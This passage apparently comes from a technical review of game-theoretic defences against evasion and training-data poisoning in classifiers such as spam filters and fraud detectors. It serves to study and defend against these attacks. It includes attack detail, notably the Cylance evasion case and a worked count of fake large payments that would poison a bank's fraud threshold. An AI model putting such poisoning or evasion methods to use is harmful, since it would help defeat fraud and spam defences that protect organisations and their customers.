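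In eight case studies, Raff and colleagues found that robust models were most useful when attackers could study the model closely, either because of an earlier data theft or because the company had shipped the model to its users. Attackers could examine the antivirus product Cylance on their own computers, for example, and learn which strings made it treat a file as harmless. At a Chinese tax office, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million. Other controls would have helped more there than a robust model, and Raff and colleagues suggest registering people in person and giving them cryptographic keys.

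The worked example supports their argument when attacks are already fairly expensive. At r = 0.09, a control that makes attacks 15% more expensive raises r above 0.1034. Attacks then stop, so the owner can use the accurate classifier and get 0.789 instead of at most 0.781. If attacks cost almost nothing, as Samsinger and colleagues expect, a 15% increase makes no difference.

There is little evidence on how often attacks occur. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to assign likelihoods to different attacks, and their cases come mostly from a public list, which cannot include attacks that nobody noticed or reported. A classifier's owner could instead have experts check a random sample of its inputs. If they find no attacks among 36 inputs, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 8% of inputs are attacks. Showing that the share is below 0.09% would require finding none among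 about 3,450 inputs. This works only if the experts can recognise an attack, and the result may no longer apply once the owner changes the defence or attackers find a reason to start.

Keeping a model secret or limiting queries to it can also offer less protection than it appears to. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. But in tests by Fenaux and colleagues, attacks prepared on ordinary substitute models raised the average error of ordinary networks from 6% to 77% on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 57% on ImageNet. Neither control would have stopped these attacks, because they required no access to the target model and no test queries. However, the substitutes had typically learned from the same public data as the targets, so a company with private training data may be safer.

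Raff and colleagues consider poisoning unrealistic for the average company. Signatures can reveal changes to stored examples, but they do not help when the attacker wrote the examples, as in a dictionary attack, where every signature would be valid.

They also assume that defences against poisoning greatly reduce accuracy, which is not always true. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) simulated vehicles that jointly train a detector of false safety messages. The attacker altered 10% of the harmless training messages in compromised vehicles. A defence that relabelled or removed suspicious messages kept the attack's success low and left accuracy on clean messages about the same. But one of the defence's five checks looks for the repeated values that this attack produces, so a more varied attack might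 do better.

Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for high-risk uses at banks, governments and companies that supply models to others, and expect more companies to need them as easier methods of attack disappear. Robust models and other controls can work together. Suppose r is 0.05 in the worked example, so that attacking either classifier is worthwhile, and a new control raises r to 0.085. The attacker still attacks the accurate classifier, whose accuracy is then 0.686. If the owner commits to the robust classifier, attacking is no longer worthwhile, and the accuracy is 0.777. To deter attacks on the accurate classifier, the control would have to more than double the cost of an attack.

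## Games with corrupted training data or an unknown attacker

Alpcan and colleagues described a game in which the attacker distorts training data, but did not find its equilibrium. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, solved a simpler game of this kind. The defender must decide whether a sequence of data came from a particular source, as an investigator might ask whether a certain camera took a photograph. The attacker wants a sequence from a different source to pass as coming from that one.

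### Recognising a source from corrupted examples

The genuine source is X and the attacker's source is Y. The defender knows X only from a training sequence in which a fraction α of the samples are false. The defender knows α but not which samples are false. The attacker also takes a sequence from Y and alters it by an average of at most L per symbol before the defender sees it. The attack therefore combines poisoning with evasion.

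The defender considers only how often each symbol occurs, not the order. False alarms, in which the defender rejects a sequence that came from X, must become exponentially rarer as the sequences get longer. This must hold for any source X and however the attacker corrupts the training data.

That requirement determines the defender's best strategy, which is to consider every way in which a share α of the training samples could be false, work out what the genuine samples would then look like, and accept the test sequence if it fits any of these versions. Barni and Tondi prove that for long sequences no permitted strategy catches more attacks, whatever the attacker does. The defender therefore has no reason to guess the attacker's plan or to choose at random, unlike in the games with two classifiers.

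Two quantities describe the game's outcome. The blinding corruption level is the smallest α at which the attacker can make Y pass for X without altering the test sequence. The security margin is the largest average alteration L at which the defender can still reliably tell X from Y for a given α. The margin falls to zero when α reaches the blinding level.

### Adding false samples or replacing real ones

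Suppose coin X lands heads 70% of the time and coin Y lands heads 30% of the time. The training sequence has 100 tosses of X, 70 heads and 30 tails. The attacker adds 40 tails. The defender sees 70 heads and 70 tails, and knows that 40 of the 140 tosses are false. The genuine coin lands heads 70% of the time if the false tosses are all tails, and 30% of the time if they are all heads. The defender cannot rule out either possibility, and so has to accept test sequences with 30% heads. The blinding level is 40/140, or 28.6%.

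An attacker who can replace tosses needs to change only 20, so the blinding level is 20%. Turning 20 heads into tails leaves 50 of each. The defender, who knows that the attacker may have changed 20 tosses, can conclude only that the original sequence had between 30 and 70 heads.

Let D be the share of Y's probability that must move to other symbols to turn Y into X. For the two coins, D is 0.4. In general, the blinding level is D/(1 + D) when the attacker adds samples and D/2 when the attacker replaces them.

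| Difference between the sources, D | Blinding level, adding | Blinding level, replacing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 40% |
| 1 (no symbol in common) | 50% | 50% |

Barni and Tondi print a blinding level of 0.1 for replacement with these two coins, but their general formula gives 0.2.

Corrupting the training data also makes evasion easier. With clean training data, the attacker has to alter about 40% of the tosses in a test sequence from Y. If 10% of the training data is false, this falls to 28.9% when the attacker added the false tosses and to 20% when they replaced genuine ones, a drop of two percentage points for each percentage point of training data replaced.

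For long sequences, the attacker gains nothing by seeing the test sequence before corrupting the training data. The symbol frequencies in a long sequence from Y are almost the same as those of Y itself, so the attacker can predict them. Hanneke and colleagues studied attackers who target a single input, which is much harder to predict. In that setting, seeing the target first makes the attack far stronger.

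The exact levels hold only for very long sequences of independent samples from a finite set of symbols. A spam filter usually judges one email at a time, so its owner cannot read a safe level of poisoning from the table.

### Attackers who know little

The attacker in this game knows Y exactly and sees the training sequence. *Blind Attacks on Machine Learners* (Beatson, Wang and Liu, 2016) instead studies an attacker who sees neither the training data nor the learner's algorithm, and knows only which family of distributions the genuine data come from. The paper derives lower bounds on the worst-case error of any learner. In terms of sample size, these bounds mean that n examples, some of them false, are no more useful than a smaller number of clean ones.

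In a mimic attack, the false data come from another member of the same family, so they look plausible. The learner knows the share of false data but not which member of the family the attacker chose. If a share a of the data is genuine, the effective number of examples is at most

n × (2a − 1)² / (1 − a),

for a between 1/2 and 3/4. With 30% false data, 1,000 examples are worth at most 533 clean ones, and with 40% they are worth at most 100. At 50% the learner may learn nothing, because it cannot tell which half is genuine.

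Suppose the family contains only the two coins above, and 40% of the tosses come from the wrong one. The share of heads is then 54% or 46%, instead of 70% or 30%. Telling the coins apart takes roughly 27 times as many tosses, so 1,000 tosses are only as informative as about 37 clean ones. The general limit of 100 is loose here, and Beatson and colleagues acknowledge that their limits may not be tight. With 25% false data, the learner needs about four times as many tosses, but the formula gives no loss.

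This attacker needs 50% false data to hide the coin completely, whereas the attacker in Barni and Tondi's game needs 28.6%. Their attacker needs less because it can make every added toss tails, which is more misleading than adding tosses of a plausible coin.

A blind attacker may also choose an ineffective attack. For example, false tosses do no harm if they happen to come from the same coin as the genuine ones. The result limits what a learner can guarantee but does not predict how much damage a particular attack will do.

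Even a learner who knows the distribution of the false data loses information. Beatson and colleagues consider an attacker who spreads false data evenly over the range of possible values. If that range has volume 1 and a fraction a of the n examples is genuine, the effective number of examples is at most n × a²/(1 − a). This limit is lower than the number of genuine examples only when more than half the data is false. With 80% false data, 1,000 examples include 200 genuine ones, but the effective number is at most 50.

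Their worked examples are estimating an average and fitting a regression line, not training a classifier. They also point out a benign use, in which people could protect their privacy by mixing false data into the records a company collects about them.

### When the defender does not know the attacker's aims

The defender in Barni and Tondi's game does not need to know what the attacker wants, because the strategy allows for every possible corruption. The drawback is that the defender has to accept any sequence that some corruption could explain. A defender with a rough idea of the attacker's aims might do better, but many game models assume that each side knows the other's payoffs exactly.

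Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, replace this assumption with adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs. For a spam filter, the method works as follows:

1. Draw a possible attacker at random, with a gain from spam that gets through, a loss from spam that the filter catches, a cost for each alteration, an appetite for risk, and beliefs about what the filter will catch.
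2. Work out which alteration would be best for that attacker.
3. Repeat this many times, and take the share of draws that lead to each alteration as its probability.

When an email arrives, the filter considers every original that a spammer could have turned into it and weights each by these probabilities.

Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad. Among legitimate emails, 1% contain "pill" and "meeting" but no other word the filter considers. Before any alteration, 0.2% of spam emails contain this pair and 5% contain only "pill". A filter that ignores attacks lets emails with the pair through because they are more often legitimate. If spammers add "meeting" to a share s of the emails with only "pill", then 0.2% + 5% × s of spam arrives with both words. This exceeds 1% when s is above 16%, and the filter should then block these emails. The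 defender therefore needs to know only whether spammers are likely to make this change more than 16% of the time, not their exact payoffs.

The attacker's beliefs are the hardest part to model. They depend on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, which depends on what the defender thinks the attacker believes, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping this chain where the defender has no further information. In their experiments, they centred the attacker's beliefs on the filter's estimate of the probability that an email is spam.

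They compared the method with naive Bayes, a standard filter that treats words as independent evidence and ignores the attacker. The simulated spammer could add one or two words to each email. The figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

| Email collection | Words added, at most | Accuracy of naive Bayes | Accuracy with adversarial risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Spambase | 1 | 76.1% | 91.9% |
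| UCI Spambase | 2 | 72.4% | 90.4% |
| Enron-Spam | 2 | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 2 | 80.0% | 95.8% |

With one added word, naive Bayes missed 50% of the spam and the new method missed 17.7%. The new method also blocked fewer legitimate emails, 1.9% compared with about 7% for naive Bayes. (The paper prints the naive Bayes rate as 0.680, but only 0.068 is consistent with that classifier's accuracy.) On the Enron and Ling-Spam collections, naive Bayes missed every spam email.

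The new method was more accurate on attacked email than naive Bayes was on unaltered email. It assumed that spammers would alter nearly all their messages, so it treated an email that looked like unaltered spam as more likely to be legitimate. This assumption helped because the simulated spammers behaved as expected. If many real spammers did not alter their emails, the method might let some of that spam through.

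Naveiro and colleagues also tested attackers whose beliefs differed from those the defender assumed. When the differences were large, their method was more accurate than a game solution that treated the attacker's beliefs as known. When the differences were small, the two performed similarly, and a defender who assumed too much uncertainty lost some accuracy. The method's accuracy stayed above 87% across these tests.

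The computation can be heavy because n words allow up to 2ⁿ possible alterations. Limiting the spammer to a few added words reduces this number, and the filter can also check just a random sample of the possible originals. A sample half the size of the full set reduced accuracy only from 91.9% to 90.5%, while a sample one tenth the size reduced it to 84.1%.

### Several possible types of attacker

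Adversarial risk analysis is used to advise one side and does not require the attacker to play an equilibrium strategy. In *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, Roussillon and Loiseau keep the equilibrium requirement but let the attacker be one of several types, each with its own payoffs. This makes it a Bayesian game, in which a player knows how likely each type of opponent is but not which type they face.

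The defender may use any classifier, which seems to make the problem hopeless. With only 50 yes-or-no features there are about 10¹⁵ possible inputs, and the number of classifiers is 2 raised to that power. Roussillon and Loiseau prove that the defender needs to choose just one number for each type of attacker, the highest average gain G that this type can obtain. Suppose an input earns the attacker U if it passes and costs the attacker C if the defender detects it. With detection probability π, the average gain is (1 − π)U − πC. This is no more than G if

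π ≥ (U − G) / (U + C).

For each input, the defender uses the smallest probability that satisfies this condition for every type, since any higher probability would only add false alarms. The defender then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and flags every input whose π is at least that large.

They illustrated the method with 284,807 card payments, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They kept the real legitimate payments but replaced the frauds with a model attacker who gains the full amount of an undetected payment and loses nothing if caught. The classifier considered only the payment amount. The bank flagged a €700 payment about 90% of the time when blocking a legitimate payment cost it 0.6% of the payment's value, and about 10% of the time when blocking one cost 7.4%.

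By the formula, a 90% detection rate at €700 corresponds to G = €70. The bank then ignores payments below €70 and flags a €140 payment half the time. A fraudster gains €70 on average from any payment of €70 or more, so attempting a larger one brings no advantage.

The bank sets G by weighing fraud against false alarms. Raising G by €1 costs it €1 on each of about 490 frauds but, at a false-alarm cost of 7.4%, saves it 7.4 cents on every legitimate payment above G. G is therefore best when about 6,600 legitimate payments (490/0.074) exceed it.

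This experiment shows the shape of the best strategy in a simple case, but it does not test how well the strategy stops real fraud. The model also fixes the number of frauds, but a fraudster who loses nothing when caught could keep submitting €700 payments until one passed. A bank would need another control to prevent this, such as blocking the card after a failed attempt.

### When choosing at random helps

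An attacker facing a fixed rule can look for the most profitable input that the rule accepts. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio prove that the defender needs only threshold rules, which flag every input whose reward to the attacker exceeds some level. In most cases the defender should choose the threshold at random.

Suppose three kinds of malicious app earn their makers $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000 before the app store can remove them, and detection costs a maker $50,000 in future earnings. If the store detects them with probabilities of 0%, 20% and 40%, a maker gains $10,000 on average from any of the three. The store can do this by flagging both of the more profitable kinds 20% of the time, only the most profitable kind another 20% of the time, and nothing the remaining 60%. The probability that the store uses a given threshold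 for flagging depends on how much the attacker's reward rises at that threshold.

The attacker also chooses at random, but only among the more rewarding options, and uses each in proportion to how often it occurs in normal behaviour. If three times as many honest apps resemble the $20,000 kind as the $30,000 kind, the attacker uses the $20,000 kind three times as often. Otherwise the store would gain more by flagging one kind than the other.

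These results assume that the attacker keeps the reward even after detection. The paper notes that this assumption does not fit email spam, since a message in the spam folder earns nothing. It fits malicious apps and fake news better, because they can do harm before anyone removes them.

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) consider a defender who has two classifiers and can switch between them for each input. They show that if the defender can learn a classifier efficiently from data, an attacker who observes enough of its decisions can learn it too. Switching at random makes the defender harder to imitate. If the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs and the defender uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's best imitation is wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of inputs.

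They first weigh this error against the defender's error. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 4% and 6% and disagree on 8% of inputs. Using each classifier half the time raises the defender's average error from 4% to 5%, and the attacker's imitation is wrong 4% of the time. Each percentage point of probability moved to the weaker classifier, up to one half, adds 0.08 points to the attacker's error and 0.02 points to the defender's. Because these rates are constant, equal mixing is best if any mixing is worthwhile. In this example, mixing is worthwhile if one point of the attacker's error is worth more than a quarter of a point of the defender's.

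Vorobeychik and Li found a similar pattern when they modelled the attacks themselves. Against targeted attacks, the defender should use both classifiers equally, whatever their accuracies. Against indiscriminate attacks, using only the more accurate one was typically best. In the game between an accurate and a robust classifier, by contrast, the best mix depended on the cost of an attack.

Random switching helps only if the classifiers differ. In experiments on Enron emails, Vorobeychik and Li trained two classifiers on separate halves of the features and switched between them with equal probability. This made an attacker's imitation less accurate, but the advantage faded as the training data grew and the two classifiers became more alike.

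### Alterations that keep an attack useful

Many of these models depend on how far the attacker can alter an input. If the limit is too generous, the defender prepares for attacks nobody would want to make. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* gives the example of an email that falsely warns of a compromised account. One alteration rewords the warning, and another replaces it with meaningless letters. The meaningless version evades the classifier more successfully but cannot persuade anyone to click on a link.

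The 2025 model excludes such alterations. The defender chooses a classifier first, and the attacker then alters each email to evade it, but the new version must stay similar to the original. A language model converts both versions into vectors, and their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The reworded email scores 0.992 and the meaningless one 0.735, so a minimum of 0.9 permits only the first. If several alterations are equally good for the attacker, the attacker in this model chooses the one that harms the defender most.

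In experiments, classifiers trained this way performed better on average than those trained against an unrestricted attacker. However, the minimum similarity is hard to set. A defender could estimate it from pairs of original and altered emails, but rarely has the originals, so the paper suggests trying several values. A high similarity score also does not guarantee that an email has kept its meaning.

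### From evasion to poisoning

Barni and Tondi's game and Beatson and colleagues' limits apply directly to poisoned training data. The experiments with adversarial risk analysis and the Bayesian game concern only evasion. Naveiro and colleagues assume clean training data and leave poisoning to future work. Their basic idea could also apply to poisoning, but the defender would have to consider every training set the attacker might have started from, rather than every original email. An attacker who altered 1% of the 4,601 emails in the UCI collection could choose them in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways.

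The best strategy against evasion can be easy to poison. In the card-payment example with a false-alarm cost of 7.4%, the bank chooses G so that about 6,600 legitimate payments exceed it. If an attacker adds slightly more than 6,600 payments of €10,000 to the training data, labelled legitimate, G rises to €10,000 and the bank stops flagging anything smaller. With a false-alarm cost of 0.6%, the attacker would need about 82,000 of these payments. A bank with a higher false-alarm cost is therefore much easier to poison. Adding that many large payments would be expensive and conspicuous, but the equilibrium strategy itself offers no protection against them.

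Chornomaz and colleagues proved that randomisation can also help against poisoning in noisy problems, but their learner does not switch between two trained classifiers with equal probability. That kind of switching may not help if both classifiers learned from the same false examples. Vorobeychik and Li's advice on when to randomise has not been shown to hold for poisoning.

A limit on similarity also restricts the two kinds of attacker unequally. An evader's email still has to advertise something or persuade the reader to click, whereas the emails in a dictionary attack can be nonsense as long as they end up in the training set.
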